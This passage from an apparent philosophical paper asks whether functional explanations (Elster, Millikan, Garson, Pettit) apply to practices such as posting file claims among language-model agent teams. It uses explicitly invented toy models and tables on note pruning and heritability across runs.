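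In *Midwife or Toad?*, a review of Van Parijs's book, the anthropologist Verdon (1985) made the harshest objections, calling the book's mechanism tautological, superfluous and impossible to refute. Van Parijs had said that a religious ritual is present because it maximises people's chances of satisfaction, compared with its absence. Verdon replied that this added nothing to Durkheim's theory that rituals strengthen social bonds. He offered an opposite theory that he found equally plausible, in which crowded rituals cause friction that makes people glad to return to their small, scattered communities. Either effect could count as satisfaction.

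Verdon also described how researchers can protect the theory from contrary evidence. Van Parijs had connected a form of marriage between cousins with joint ownership of land. If the two occur together, a researcher can cite satisfaction as the explanation. If they don't, the researcher can say that another variable was overlooked, or that each marriage system is the best among its near neighbours and so both can persist. Verdon's complaint applies to any account of a team's habits that infers that a habit is beneficial because it continues. The complaint is easier to answer for agents, because an experimenter can count overwritten edits without knowing whether the agents kept posting claims.

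The border between reinforcement and deliberate choice is also unclear. Vromen (2016), in *Evolutionary Approaches in Economics*, found that Van Parijs sometimes reserved evolutionary explanation for people who act without deliberating, and sometimes used it to explain the preferences and beliefs that people bring to their deliberation. Vromen judged the second reading more plausible, with reinforcement explaining how people's beliefs come to agree. That reading fits agents that post claims because past results have led them to expect a benefit.

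### An illustrative model of upkeep

A toy model illustrates how many turns it takes for upkeep to look different from lingering. Its numbers are invented, and no one has measured them in a real team.

Let p be the share of occasions on which agents follow the practice, here the share of edits that they announce with a claim. At each turn, the team loses a fraction d of the practice, because agents forget it, or old notes drop out of the context. The registered benefit wins some of it back at rate g. Then

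next p = p − dp + gp(1 − p).

The gain depends on p because claims have to occur before they can do any good, and on 1 − p because only edits without claims can be converted. The practice holds steady when the gain equals the loss, which means g(1 − p) = d, or

p = 1 − d/g.

This level is above zero only if g is greater than d. With d = 0.1 and g = 0.3, it is 0.67, so agents post claims for about two in three edits. The next table starts from that level and compares three values of g. In the last row, the benefit no longer registers at all.

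| Gain from benefit | Start | After 1 turn | After 5 turns | After 22 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| g = 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| g = 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

After one turn, the practice with no support at all has fallen only from 0.67 to 0.60. An observer who watched ten edits would expect between six and seven claims either way. After 22 turns, the difference is obvious. A very short run can therefore hardly distinguish a practice that its benefit maintains from one that is fading away. (How many observations an experiment would need is a matter for the later section on testing.)

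A yes-or-no question about feedback would miss the case in the middle row. The benefit slows the practice's decline but is too weak to offset the losses. During the first few turns, the practice is more common than it would be without the benefit, but the benefit doesn't maintain it.

The practice lingers longer when d is smaller. With no benefit, it halves in about 7 turns when d is 0.1 and in about 69 turns when d is 0.01. If d is zero, it never declines, even without a benefit. An append-only board that shows every agent the same advice might come close to this case, and an observer could then learn little, even from a long run, about whether the benefit mattered.

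The growth term also has a weakness, which is that the practice would grow in the same pattern if agents were copying the claims they see. Copying too depends on how many claims there are to copy and how many edits still lack one. Suppose copying adds a rate of 0.15 and registered benefit adds another 0.15. Together they hold the practice at 0.67, as before. Copying alone would hold it at 1 − 0.1/0.15, or 0.33. The benefit then explains why claims precede two edits in three instead of one in three, but not why agents make any claims.

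A simple version of Verdon's objection applies here. Solving for g = 0.3 from an observed p = 0.67 and d = 0.1 does not show that the benefit maintains the practice, because some value of g fits any steady level above zero. The model supports an explanation only if g comes from separate evidence, such as a comparison of what agents do after reading accurate and altered reports of how past claims turned out.

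### Training and design as rivals

Copying at least depends on earlier claims. The weights could produce a steady practice without any history. Suppose that at each turn the agents take up claims for a fraction b of the edits that lack them, whatever has happened before:

next p = p − dp + b(1 − p).

The practice now settles at b/(b + d). With d = 0.1 and b = 0.2, that is 0.67 again, with no contribution from the benefit. Someone who saw only the steady level couldn't tell the two processes apart. If every trace of the practice vanished, p would stay at zero in the upkeep model, because there would be no claims to bring any benefit. With the disposition, p would climb back to 0.20 after one turn and 0.34 after two.

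A developer's standing instruction works like a large b. The software puts the rule back into the context each time, so the practice recovers from any lapse. Training may have had a similar effect without anyone writing a rule. A model trained on a lot of programmers' text might tend to leave notes for colleagues, follow the notes it finds, and announce which file it is about to edit.

Training is itself a feedback process. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe it as a form of artificial selection when considering whether language models have internal states that represent the world. On one family of theories, a state represents something only if a selection process gave it the function of doing so, and they argue that training is such a process. A developer gives the model the beginning of a text, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts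 the weights to reduce the error. Arrangements of weights that reduce the error tend to remain, and their function is whatever they contribute to reducing it.

They acknowledge that mutations in evolution are random, while training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. They don't think this difference affects the argument, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. By Van Parijs's contrast, though, training looks more like reinforcement than natural selection, because it repeatedly alters one set of weights instead of eliminating rivals from a population of models.

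Even if training counts as selection, we still need to show what it selected. A model trained on programmers' text is rewarded for predicting that text accurately. If programmers often announce which file they are about to edit, the model will learn to predict such announcements, whether or not they prevented a loss. Programmers may have written the announcements because they benefited from them, so there could be a feedback loop, but it would run through the programmers and would have ended before the model existed. In the later phase of training that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, people or other models rate responses for quality, and a habit of leaving clear notes might earn high ratings without helping any later agent.

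Training would be a closer match if a developer gave agents long tasks, scored the finished work, and adjusted the weights based on the scores. Suppose agents that wrote and followed notes finished more tasks, and the adjustments strengthened that habit for that reason. The benefit of notes would then help explain why the model writes and follows them. This would be a functional explanation with a slow loop, in which each cycle is an update to the weights.

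That loop has stopped by the time the team starts work. The weights are fixed, so the disposition no longer depends on results and won't weaken even if notes turn out to be useless for this team's task. The agents have it because of its history, not because of their present results.

### Functions that a new note can inherit

A note that an agent wrote a minute ago has had no time to do any good, but it may still seem natural to say that it has a function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein cite, gave an account of how something so new can have a function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984).

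Roughly, the proper function of a thing is what its ancestors did that helps explain why things of that kind still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and produce offspring with hearts. This definition doesn't cover things without ancestors. A chameleon on an unusual surface may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. But the mechanism that arranges its colours has ancestors, and they matched the animal's skin to whatever it was sitting on. So the new pattern has the function of matching this particular surface. Millikan calls this a derived proper function, because the pattern gets it from the mechanism that produced it.

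Suppose that training did favour writing notes because notes guided later work. When agent A writes that everyone should post a claim before editing, its entry has the derived function of guiding the other agents' edits in this code base. The entry has that function before anyone reads it, and would have it even if A had misunderstood the problem and the advice made matters worse, just as a chameleon's pattern is for camouflage even when it comes out the wrong colour.

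A derived function can therefore explain what an entry is for and why a model of this kind produces entries at all. But an entry can have a derived function before it has produced any benefit, so the function gives no reason to think that this entry's benefit keeps the practice going. Showing that the entry persists because it works requires evidence from the run itself, since its function comes from the history of the weights.

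Later claims, by contrast, can have ancestors within the run. If agents repeat claims because earlier ones prevented losses, then preventing losses is part of the reason claims persist. On Millikan's definition, claims would begin to acquire that function directly, from their own record. The practice could then have one function from training and another from its results in the run, and the two may differ. For example, training might have favoured notes that look orderly to a rater, while the claims that survive in this team are terse and ugly but effective.

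### What each loop explains

Skinner described a case in which a fast and a slow process produce the same behaviour. A duckling follows its mother partly because natural selection has made ducklings tend to move towards large moving objects. Ducklings have also evolved to find being near such an object rewarding, and this reward strengthens following during the duckling's life. Skinner called the two processes redundant, since either one keeps the duckling close to its mother. An observer who only sees the duckling following its mother can't tell how much each process contributes.

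Training and results could overlap in the same way, and how much the results matter depends on the strength of the disposition. The two growth terms can go into one equation:

next p = p − dp + (gp + b)(1 − p).

With d = 0.1 and g = 0.3 as before, the practice settles at these levels:

| Disposition from training | With the benefit | Without the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (b = 0.01) | 0.68 | 0.09 |
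| Strong (b = 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.67 |

If the disposition is weak, training explains why an occasional claim appears, and the benefit explains why claims become and remain common. If the disposition is strong, claims would be common anyway, and the benefit makes them slightly more common. The fast loop is equally sensitive to results in both rows, but the practice largely depends on it only in the first.

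The two loops often explain different things. Suppose two teams have the same weights. One team's agents work on many small files, and their notes fill up with entries about claims. The other team works mainly on one very large file. Its agents try claims too, but each claim blocks everyone else for an hour, and after several entries complaining about this, the agents begin to take short turns instead. A disposition to write and follow notes helps explain why both teams developed a practice through their notes. Because both teams share that disposition, it can't by itself explain why one posts claims and the other takes turns. The recorded results can explain that difference if they are what led the second team to change.

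A difference between teams isn't sufficient evidence of this. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, populations could settle on a name that worked no better than any other, so two teams might also diverge through an early accident that copying then preserved. Similarity between teams doesn't always point to training either, since several teams could separately find the same good solution. There would be stronger evidence against the fast loop if agents posted claims at the same rate whether they had read that claims worked or that they failed. Training or copying would then explain both this particular practice and the general capacity, without the fast loop.

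The slow process may also make a fast one possible. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* says of animals that evolution explains why reinforcement exists, and that reinforcement explains behaviour in the same way evolution does. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11*, Skinner says that natural selection prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past, and that reinforcement partly corrects this by letting new consequences shape behaviour during a lifetime.

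A model's training is similarly limited to what its developers had available, so it can't have included the results of this team's work on this code base. If training produced agents that respond to recorded results, the slow loop explains why they respond, and their response lets the fast loop determine which practice lasts. Citing training as an objection to the fast loop would then be like denying that food is why a rat presses a lever, on the grounds that evolution made food rewarding.

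## What it takes for a practice to be kept because of its effect

For a team's results to determine which of its practices last, the team must keep some practices and drop others because of what those practices achieve. Philosophers of biology have worked out in detail what this "because" requires, since the same problem arises with organs.

### The selected-effects theory

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for doing. Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) gives the example of zebra stripes. If biologists are right that stripes deter biting flies, then striped zebras left more offspring because flies bit them less, and zebras have stripes today partly for that reason.

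The theory distinguishes a trait's functions from its accidental benefits. A nose helps people breathe and holds up glasses, but only breathing explains why people have noses. The theory also allows for malfunction. A trait's function depends on its history, not on what it can do now, so a broken arm still has the functions arms evolved to perform.

The theory explains why a trait occurs in a population at all. The trait doesn't have to be common. In a later article on the theory, Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1% of males look like females. Selection can keep a trait this rare, and the trait still has a function. Likewise, a practice that only one agent in four follows could persist because of its effect.

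On the selected-effects theory, a feedback loop alone is not enough. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, retells a counterexample by Christopher Boorse in which a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to fix it. The leak persists because of its effect, but nobody would call knocking out scientists its function. Elster's definition excludes the leak because it benefits no one, and the selected-effects theory excludes it because it was never selected over an alternative.

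Ruth Millikan, whose account of proper functions came up in connection with training, added that the thing must also be a copy. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, sets out her definition and defends it. B is a reproduction of A if B resembles A in some respect because A caused the resemblance, so that a different A would have led to a correspondingly different B. A photocopy passes this test, since other marks on the original would have produced other marks on the copy. A child's left arm is not a reproduction of a parent's left arm. If both parents had lost theirs in childhood, the child would still have been born with one. (The genes are copies, and they produce the arm.)

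A thing then has a direct proper function F, in simplified form, when three conditions hold:

1. Some of its ancestors did F.
2. Things with a certain inherited character did F more often than things without it, and the character was the reason.
3. That difference helps explain why the thing exists now, for example because it led to more copies.

### Retention without copying

Garson accepts the selected-effects theory but thinks its requirement of copying is arbitrary. In his generalised version, a trait's function is the activity that caused either its differential reproduction or its differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some things last while others disappear because of what they do, without any of them having to multiply.

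His main example is selection among synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In a normal kitten, about 80% of the cells in the visual part of the brain respond to both eyes. If experimenters cover one eye for the first months of life, most of these cells come to respond only to the other eye. The active eye's connections must have driven out the inactive ones, because kittens that grow up in complete darkness, with neither eye in use, keep roughly the normal pattern. They wouldn't if disuse alone made connections wither. Synapses don't have offspring, but a synapse that survives this process is there because it carried visual information and its rival didn't.

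Learning by trial and error is another example. An infant tries several cries and finds that a piercing one brings its father sooner, so it uses that cry more often. Millikan would say that each successful cry is copied from an earlier one. Garson thinks it is more natural to say that the infant has kept one disposition and lost others, in which case nothing was copied.

He argues that the broader theory does everything the older one does. It explains why the synapse is there, separates its function from its accidental effects, and accounts for the possibility that it malfunctions. Anyone who accepted the older theory for those reasons should accept the broader one too.

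Garson does not count every kind of strengthening as selection. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to activate the other, and this can happen without any other connection growing weaker. Garson holds that such a process may amplify a function the connection already has but can't give it a new one. The same goes for a memory in which reading a note raises its score but no note ever loses its place.

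### Why rocks don't have functions

If outlasting others is enough to give a trait a function, the theory seems to apply to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain. Hardness explains which rocks are left, but no biologist would say that a rock's hardness has a function or that a rock malfunctions when it crumbles.

Garson originally answered that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Rocks scattered on a beach don't affect one another this way, since each erodes at its own rate. Karen Neander replied that in a pile of rocks, the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson then borrowed a measure called linkage, the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in a pyramid have 18 touching pairs out of 45, a linkage of 0.4, which he considered too low for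 a proper population.

This didn't work for long. Roloff pointed out that in a pile of three rocks, each can touch both of the others, which gives a linkage of 1. Brandon Conley put the rocks in a shaking container, where every rock eventually hits every other. Peter Schulte suggested that the members of a population must compete, so that one harms another's chances by improving its own. The rocks don't meet this requirement, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one.

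Garson thought this was close but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool as it drinks helps itself and harms the others, but it isn't competing with them. In 2024 he amended his definition of a population to individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting, surviving or reproducing because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. The effect can be helpful or harmful. Rocks in a tumbler don't qualify, because they collide but don't use up anything that other rocks need.

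Garson also argued that requiring things to be copied wouldn't have solved the problem. Clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection when they split and grow, and one philosopher imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Both cases involve copying, but neither the crystals nor the bearings have functions. Another critic, Pierrick Bourrat, asked why we shouldn't just accept that rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson replied that a definition meant to capture what biologists call functions should broadly match their judgments about which things have functions.

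### Roloff's defence of copying

Roloff wrote before this amendment, and one of his objections was that Garson couldn't say where a population ends. In one of Garson's examples, an octopus attacks a crab, gets hurt, and retreats from crabs afterwards because the pain weakened the synapse that led to attack. The relevant population seems to be two synapses. But the octopus also competes with other octopuses, and its synapses die if it does. Its rivals' synapses would therefore belong to the population too, if the test is whether members affect one another's chances. Garson's shared-resource clause helps, since synapses in different animals don't draw on the same target cell. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because animals that compete for food still affect one another's synapses indirectly.

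The amendment does not answer Roloff's other objections. Copying can make a trait more common by adding instances of it, but if things can only persist or disappear, a trait's share can rise only because the population shrinks. Persistence also preserves a whole individual with nearly all its properties, so it explains why that individual still exists, not why one of its traits spread. Roloff concludes that functions gained by persistence are at best borderline cases, though he grants that they may explain something. He would instead say that the synapse has a derived function, which comes from the brain mechanism that shaped it.

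The point about whole individuals also applies to notes in a file. Suppose one note contains advice to post a claim before editing and advice to indent with tabs. If the software keeps the note because claims prevent lost edits, the advice about tabs stays too. We can still say that the note lasted because of its advice about claims, since a note with only the advice about tabs would have been removed. But to learn this, we need to compare notes that differ in one piece of advice.

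### Sixty notes and fifty places

Notes in a store with limited space can fit Garson's amended definition. They are of the same type, they share a resource (the places in the store), and a place taken by one note is unavailable to the others. If 60 notes compete for 50 places, every note can affect every other, so all 1,770 pairs count and the linkage is 1. If the store had six folders, each with 10 notes and its own limit, only 270 pairs would count and the linkage would be about 0.15. It would then make more sense to treat the notes as six populations.

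An unlimited append-only file keeps every entry, so there is no differential retention, and no entry affects another's chance of being kept. Garson discusses a similar case in which two strains of bacteria grow in one test tube with unlimited resources. The faster-growing strain makes up more and more of the total, and the biologist Richard Lewontin called this natural selection. On Garson's definition, the strains don't form one population, because they affect each other no more than they would in separate tubes.

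The agents' contexts are limited, though, even if the file is not. If an agent reads only five entries before each edit, the entries compete for those five places even when none can be deleted. In that case, the agents retain a pattern of which entries they read.

We can't tell which effect decides the outcome just from knowing that there is competition for places. Suppose, with invented figures, that our four agents have written 60 notes and the software has to discard 10. Each time an agent reads a note, it then makes one edit, which may be lost.

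| Subject of the notes | Notes | Hour written | Readings per note | Edits lost per 100 without the note | Edits lost per 100 with it | Edits saved by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a file before editing | 10 | 1 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Checking before a risky merge | 10 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Wording of log messages | 10 | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claiming a whole directory | 10 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 5 | −10 |
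| Everything else | 20 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The ten notes about claiming files, for example, are read 200 times in total and save 6 edits per 100 readings, or 12 edits. All 60 notes together save 22 edits. The next table shows which notes each rule discards and how many edits the remaining 50 would save if the same mix of work came up again.

| Pruning rule | Notes discarded | Edits saved by the rest |
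|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Claiming a file | 10 |
| Fewest readings first | Risky merges | 12 |
| Smallest measured benefit first | Claiming a directory | 32 |

If notes are pruned by age, a note survives because an agent wrote it recently. If they are pruned by retrieval count, it survives because its wording often matches the task at hand. In Garson's terms, the function of the notes that survive this second rule would be to come up in searches. The notes about log messages come up most often, though they don't prevent any lost edits. Of the pruning rules, only the last makes a note's survival depend on preventing lost edits.

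Even that rule depends on what the software measures. The table compares edits made with and without a note, which requires sometimes withholding notes, as Bai and colleagues did with critiques. Suppose the software instead recorded only what share of edits survived after an agent read each note. The notes on risky merges would score 70%, because those merges often go wrong even with good advice. The harmful notes about directories would score 95%, because agents happen to read them before easy edits. The software would then discard the notes on merges, as the retrieval rule does, even though reading one of them saves more than reading any other note.

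The benefit of claiming files didn't decide the first round of pruning, however. If those notes had saved nothing, they would have tied with the notes on log messages, but both groups would still have ranked above the harmful notes and stayed out of the ten worst, which were the only ones removed. Now suppose the agents write ten more notes, each of which saves 3 edits per 100 readings, and the software prunes again. This time it removes the notes on log messages. If the notes about claiming files had also saved nothing, the two groups would have tied for the last ten places, and on average half of the notes about claiming files would have been removed. Their benefit now helps explain why all ten are still there. How much a note's benefit explains its survival therefore depends on how scarce places are and how good the other notes are.

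A store can also prune by outcome without competition between records. The deletion rule that Xiong and colleagues tested removes a record when its average score falls to a fixed threshold, regardless of how other records score, and CoMem's pool has a similar threshold. If such a store has plenty of room and each note is read regardless of the others, the notes resemble the scattered rocks, and under Garson's definition they would have no functions. But a note in this store can last because it prevents lost edits, and it would be removed if it stopped preventing them. This satisfies Elster's feedback condition if the feedback path includes other agents' behaviour. Elster's definition excludes rocks without requiring a population, because it requires a benefit to some group.

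So the population requirement may determine whether a note has a function in the biologist's sense, but whether the note is still there because of its benefit depends on what the pruning rule responds to.

### Whether reading a note copies it

If Millikan and Roloff are right that functions require copies, a note in a notes file can have a function only if it is copied. Staying in the file all day is persistence, not reproduction. But each time an agent opens the file, the software puts the note's text into the agent's context, so a note that agents read 40 times has been copied 40 times. The text in the context counts as a copy by Millikan's test because different words in the file would have produced different words in the context.

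Most of these copies are never copied themselves. Each comes from the same original in the file and disappears when the agent's context is cleared. Millikan allows several copies of one model to form a family, as photocopies of one page do, so this doesn't disqualify them. Her third condition is harder to meet, because the benefit of earlier copies has to help explain why the later ones exist. If the software retrieves notes by matching words, agents would get the same copies whether or not the earlier ones had helped. If it ranks notes by the edits they have saved, past benefits lead to further copies, and the condition can hold.

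Even where a note only persists, the practice of writing such notes may be copied. Suppose agent B reads A's claim, "taking parser.py until noon", and later writes "taking lexer.py until three". To test whether B copied the form, we can ask what B would have written if A's claim had been worded differently. If B would have followed the different wording, its claim is a copy of A's. If B would have written the same thing without seeing any claim, because its weights dispose it to, then the two claims are alike because they come from the same weights, and neither is a copy of the other.

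This reduces what is at stake between Garson and Roloff for our example. Roloff is right that a note's persistence can't by itself explain why claims became more common. The note has to lead agents to post claims, which other agents read and imitate, and each of those steps can add new instances. On the other hand, Garson's theory lets us say something about the note itself, such as that it has outlasted its rivals because it saves edits. A full explanation of the practice will often need both. (How faithfully such copying preserves differences between teams is a question of heritability, which the next section takes up.)

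### When writer and reader both have reason to continue

A claim has no effect unless another agent responds to it. Millikan described how a practice that depends on such responses can persist. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) summarises her view that words and other linguistic devices have "stabilizing functions" between speakers and hearers. Speakers keep using a device because hearers respond to it in a certain way, and hearers keep responding that way because it serves them too. The choice of device is partly arbitrary, since another would have worked if both sides had settled on it.

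In the notes file, the agent that posts a claim gets to finish its edit without interference, and the agent that reads the claim avoids starting work that would collide with it. Each benefit depends on what the other side does. If agents often claimed files that they never edited, readers would be held up for nothing and might begin to ignore claims, which would make posting them pointless. Neither side had a reason to keep using the first mailbox on the OpenAI agents' message board, because nobody wrote to it.

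A device can sometimes fail without losing its function, but if the two sides are responding to results, a long series of failures should weaken the practice.

That last condition needs checking for language models. Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that the words a model produces are meaningful because the model learned from a long history of people using those words for a purpose. Its output therefore belongs to the same lineage, whatever does or doesn't go on in its mind. By the same reasoning, a claim in the notes file could inherit a stabilising function from the programmers' messages in the training text. The team's own results stabilise the practice only if writers become less likely to post claims after other agents ignore them, and readers become less likely to respect claims after earlier ones prove false.

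### Resilience without a history of selection

All the accounts so far look for the benefit in a practice's past. Pettit proposed that even a benefit that has played no part in that past can explain why the practice is resilient, meaning why it would survive disturbances, including ones that never occur. He came to this idea through rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by people's interests. He argued that outside the narrow range of economic behaviour, the theory is best understood as explaining why patterns are robust, not why they arose. If we allow explanations of that kind, functional explanations can work in the same way.

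Pettit illustrated the idea with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes it off course, so it never touches a post. Its own motion fully explains the path it has taken. But if something knocked it sideways, the posts would send it back. The posts explain why we can rely on the ball to keep to its path, even though they have not yet affected it.

Pettit's social example is golf clubs. Business people may join a golf club because they like golf, without thinking about the contacts they make there. Those contacts may have played no part in how the club began or why its members have stayed. But if members started to leave, they would find themselves without useful contacts, which would give them a reason to come back. The benefit to business then explains why the membership is hard to dislodge. Pettit calls this virtual selection, because the selection would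 happen only if the practice came under pressure.

The same could be true of the four agents. They might post claims because their weights dispose them to imitate what they find in a shared file, and one agent happened to post the first claim. Claims prevent lost edits, but if no agent records this and no software prunes the notes, that benefit does nothing to sustain the practice. If someone then tidied the notes file and deleted every claim, the agents would have no examples to imitate and would stop posting them. Within an hour, two edits might disappear. An agent looking into the missing code might work out that another agent overwrote it, and suggest that everyone announce which file they are working on. The agents would then be posting claims again because claims prevent lost edits.

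If that is what would happen, the benefit makes the practice resilient now, even if nobody ever tidies the file. For it to happen, the agents have to notice the lost edits, trace them to the missing claims before the run ends, and choose claims as the remedy. If they would instead give each agent its own copy of the code, then the protection of edits is resilient, and claims are just one way to provide it.

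A practice can come back for reasons other than its benefit. In the earlier model of upkeep, a strong disposition from training restored claims within a few turns after every trace of them had gone. Agents with that disposition would start posting claims again before losing any edits, and would do the same on a project where claims were useless. Their practice is resilient, but its benefit doesn't explain why. Pettit's explanation requires that agents would restore claims where claims help and let them lapse where they don't.

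Virtual selection also doesn't explain why the first agent posted a claim, or why the team has kept posting them so far. Pettit acknowledges this by treating resilience as a separate thing to explain. Virtual selection doesn't show that the feedback condition has held during the run either, because in this example no effect of a claim has yet led to another claim. It also doesn't protect a practice from every disturbance. The agents might recover from a tidied notes file but not from a crash that also erased the record of their lost edits.

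Pettit's proposal resembles Cohen's in relying on what would happen. Cohen used the fact that a practice would bring a benefit to explain why the practice occurs. Pettit uses a similar fact to explain only why the practice would survive, a weaker thesis that is easier to defend when nobody can point to a feedback loop. If the claims lapse and the agents bring them back after losing edits, the selection is no longer virtual, and from then on the benefit is part of the reason the team posts claims.

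## What carries over from one run to the next

Suppose the four agents finish a task and somebody ends the run. The software clears each agent's context and deletes the notes file. Later, four agents with the same weights start on another part of the program. They don't have the advice about claims, the reports that claimed edits survived, or the descriptions of edits that disappeared before the claims began. They still have their weights and standing instructions. They may also find traces of the earlier work in the code, such as a comment explaining why an agent split a large file in two.

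If the second team also begins to post claims, the reason claims recur from run to run may differ from the reason they persisted through the first run. Saved edits could explain why the first team kept posting claims until it finished, but they can't explain why the second team posts them unless some trace of the first team's results reached it.

Claims could recur across runs for at least three reasons. The weights may dispose every team to post claims, regardless of the results. Each team may start from nothing and keep posting claims after discovering that they save edits. Or earlier teams may pass the practice on to later ones. Heritability, the degree to which differences between earlier runs reappear as differences between their successors, matters only for the third explanation. Without it, we can't say that a later team posts claims because of what claims did for an earlier one.

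### Lewontin's conditions and the strict view

Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most cited summary of the theory.

1. Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable.

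We can apply these conditions to runs by treating a later run that starts from a team's saved memory as that team's offspring. Teams vary in how often they post claims. They differ in fitness if, for instance, a developer starts more new runs from the notes of teams that lost few edits. The third condition holds if the new teams resemble the old ones in whatever made the developer choose the old teams' notes.

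On a strict view, even persistence within one run needs heritability, because natural selection is the best model of how an effect can explain the thing that produces it, and selection requires all three conditions. A single run of one team has no offspring, so whatever keeps its claims going until the evening is just habit or learning. On this view, we shouldn't say the practice has a function until it has spread to later teams because of what it did. Roloff's defence of copying supports this view, since he held that persistence explains why a particular thing is still there but not why its kind has spread.

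Elster's feedback condition requires that the effect maintain the practice, but it doesn't require successors. A rat may press a lever because pressing has brought it food, even if it never has offspring. On Garson's retention view, too, a thing can have a function without being copied. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents with variation, selection and retention but no copying of parameters. The agents propose norms, learn from observed results and vote. The software then broadcasts the adopted norm to the group for the next round, which retains the norm between rounds as inheritance retains traits between generations.

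The strict view also has an odd consequence. Suppose an experimenter traces every step by which Monday's saved edits led to more claims that day. On the strict view, those claims have no functional explanation yet, but they might gain one if a developer reuses the notes on Tuesday. A defender could reasonably reply that the explanation would apply only to Tuesday's claims, but that reply addresses why the practice recurs and leaves open why it persisted on Monday.

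The strict view is right that persistence requires some transmission, but this transmission happens within the run. A claim at three o'clock has to depend on how claims turned out at two o'clock, and it couldn't if the software wiped all memory after every edit. Heritability between runs isn't defined for one run, because a single run has no differences that could reappear later.

### Measuring inheritance between runs

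Cuadros and colleagues define "heritable" operationally, as describing a memory that is durable enough for an agent to reload, influential enough to shape behaviour, and portable enough to affect future agents, sessions or versions of the system. A lesson that exists only in an agent's context may be influential, but it isn't durable if the software clears the context. A file that nobody acts on is durable but not influential, and shorthand that only its author can decode isn't portable.

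This definition applies to one memory at a time, but biologists use heritability to describe a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as a measure of how predictably a trait passes from parent to offspring. Something can be heritable in one sense but not the other. If a company starts every run from the same notes file, its advice may be durable, influential and portable. But the file doesn't create differences between runs, so the heritability of the practice may be close to zero. Similarly, people inherit the tendency to have ten fingers, but most differences in the number of fingers adults have come from accidents.

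To measure heritability, we can regress the practice's rate in successor runs on its rate in their predecessors. Let x be the share of edits that a team announces with a claim, and y the same share for its successor. The regression fits the line

y = a + bx,

where the slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and each sum runs over all the pairs. If b is 1 and two predecessors' rates differ by ten points, their successors' rates also differ by ten points, on average. If b is 0, knowing a predecessor's rate doesn't help to predict its successor's.

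In the following invented example, ten teams with the same weights each complete a run. An experimenter then starts two successors to each team, one with an empty notes file and one with the team's saved notes. The figures are percentages of edits announced with a claim.

| Team | First run | Successor, notes deleted | Successor, notes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | 51 |
| 2 | 45 | 56 | 48 |
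| 3 | 50 | 74 | 61 |
| 4 | 55 | 41 | 47 |
| 5 | 60 | 74 | 69 |
| 6 | 60 | 46 | 53 |
| 7 | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| 8 | 70 | 49 | 62 |
| 9 | 75 | 71 | 74 |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | 72 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Slope b | | 0 | 0.6 |

The practice appears in all 30 runs, at the same average rate in each column. In the ten runs with deleted notes, the practice always recurs without being inherited, because the shared weights lead each team to develop it afresh. When notes are saved, an average of 60% of any difference between two predecessors reappears in their successors. An observer who only counted the runs that contained claims would miss this inheritance.

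Ten pairs give only a rough estimate of the slope. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 with saved notes and from about −0.75 to 0.75 with deleted notes. A positive slope could also come from a shared code base, just as parents and offspring often share surroundings as well as genes. Two runs on the same code base may both have many claims because their files often collide, but this would tend to produce a positive slope with deleted notes too. The relation also may not be a straight line. If one entry about claims influences a successor as much as fifty do, differences among the teams that post the most claims won't carry over.

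The slope also determines how much selection between runs can achieve. Suppose a developer starts all future runs from the notes of the three teams that posted the most claims. Those teams average 75%, which is 15 points above the overall average. The expected change in the next set of runs is the slope times this difference:

0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

The average should rise from 60% to 69%. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much a herd will change. If the slope were zero, the developer's choice would make no difference.

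A positive slope still doesn't mean that a practice recurs because of its benefit. A useless habit, such as starting every note with the date, could have the same slope. The benefit helps explain recurrence if teams that lose fewer edits because of claims have more successors. Even with one successor per team, the benefit can help explain recurrence if agents save the advice about claims only when claims have worked.

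### Recurrence without inheritance

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same simulated world ten times from identical starting conditions. Its 50 agents all ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and each had a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself. The agents had no assigned task and could post publicly, send private messages or talk in groups. Every run started afresh, so nothing could carry over from one to another.

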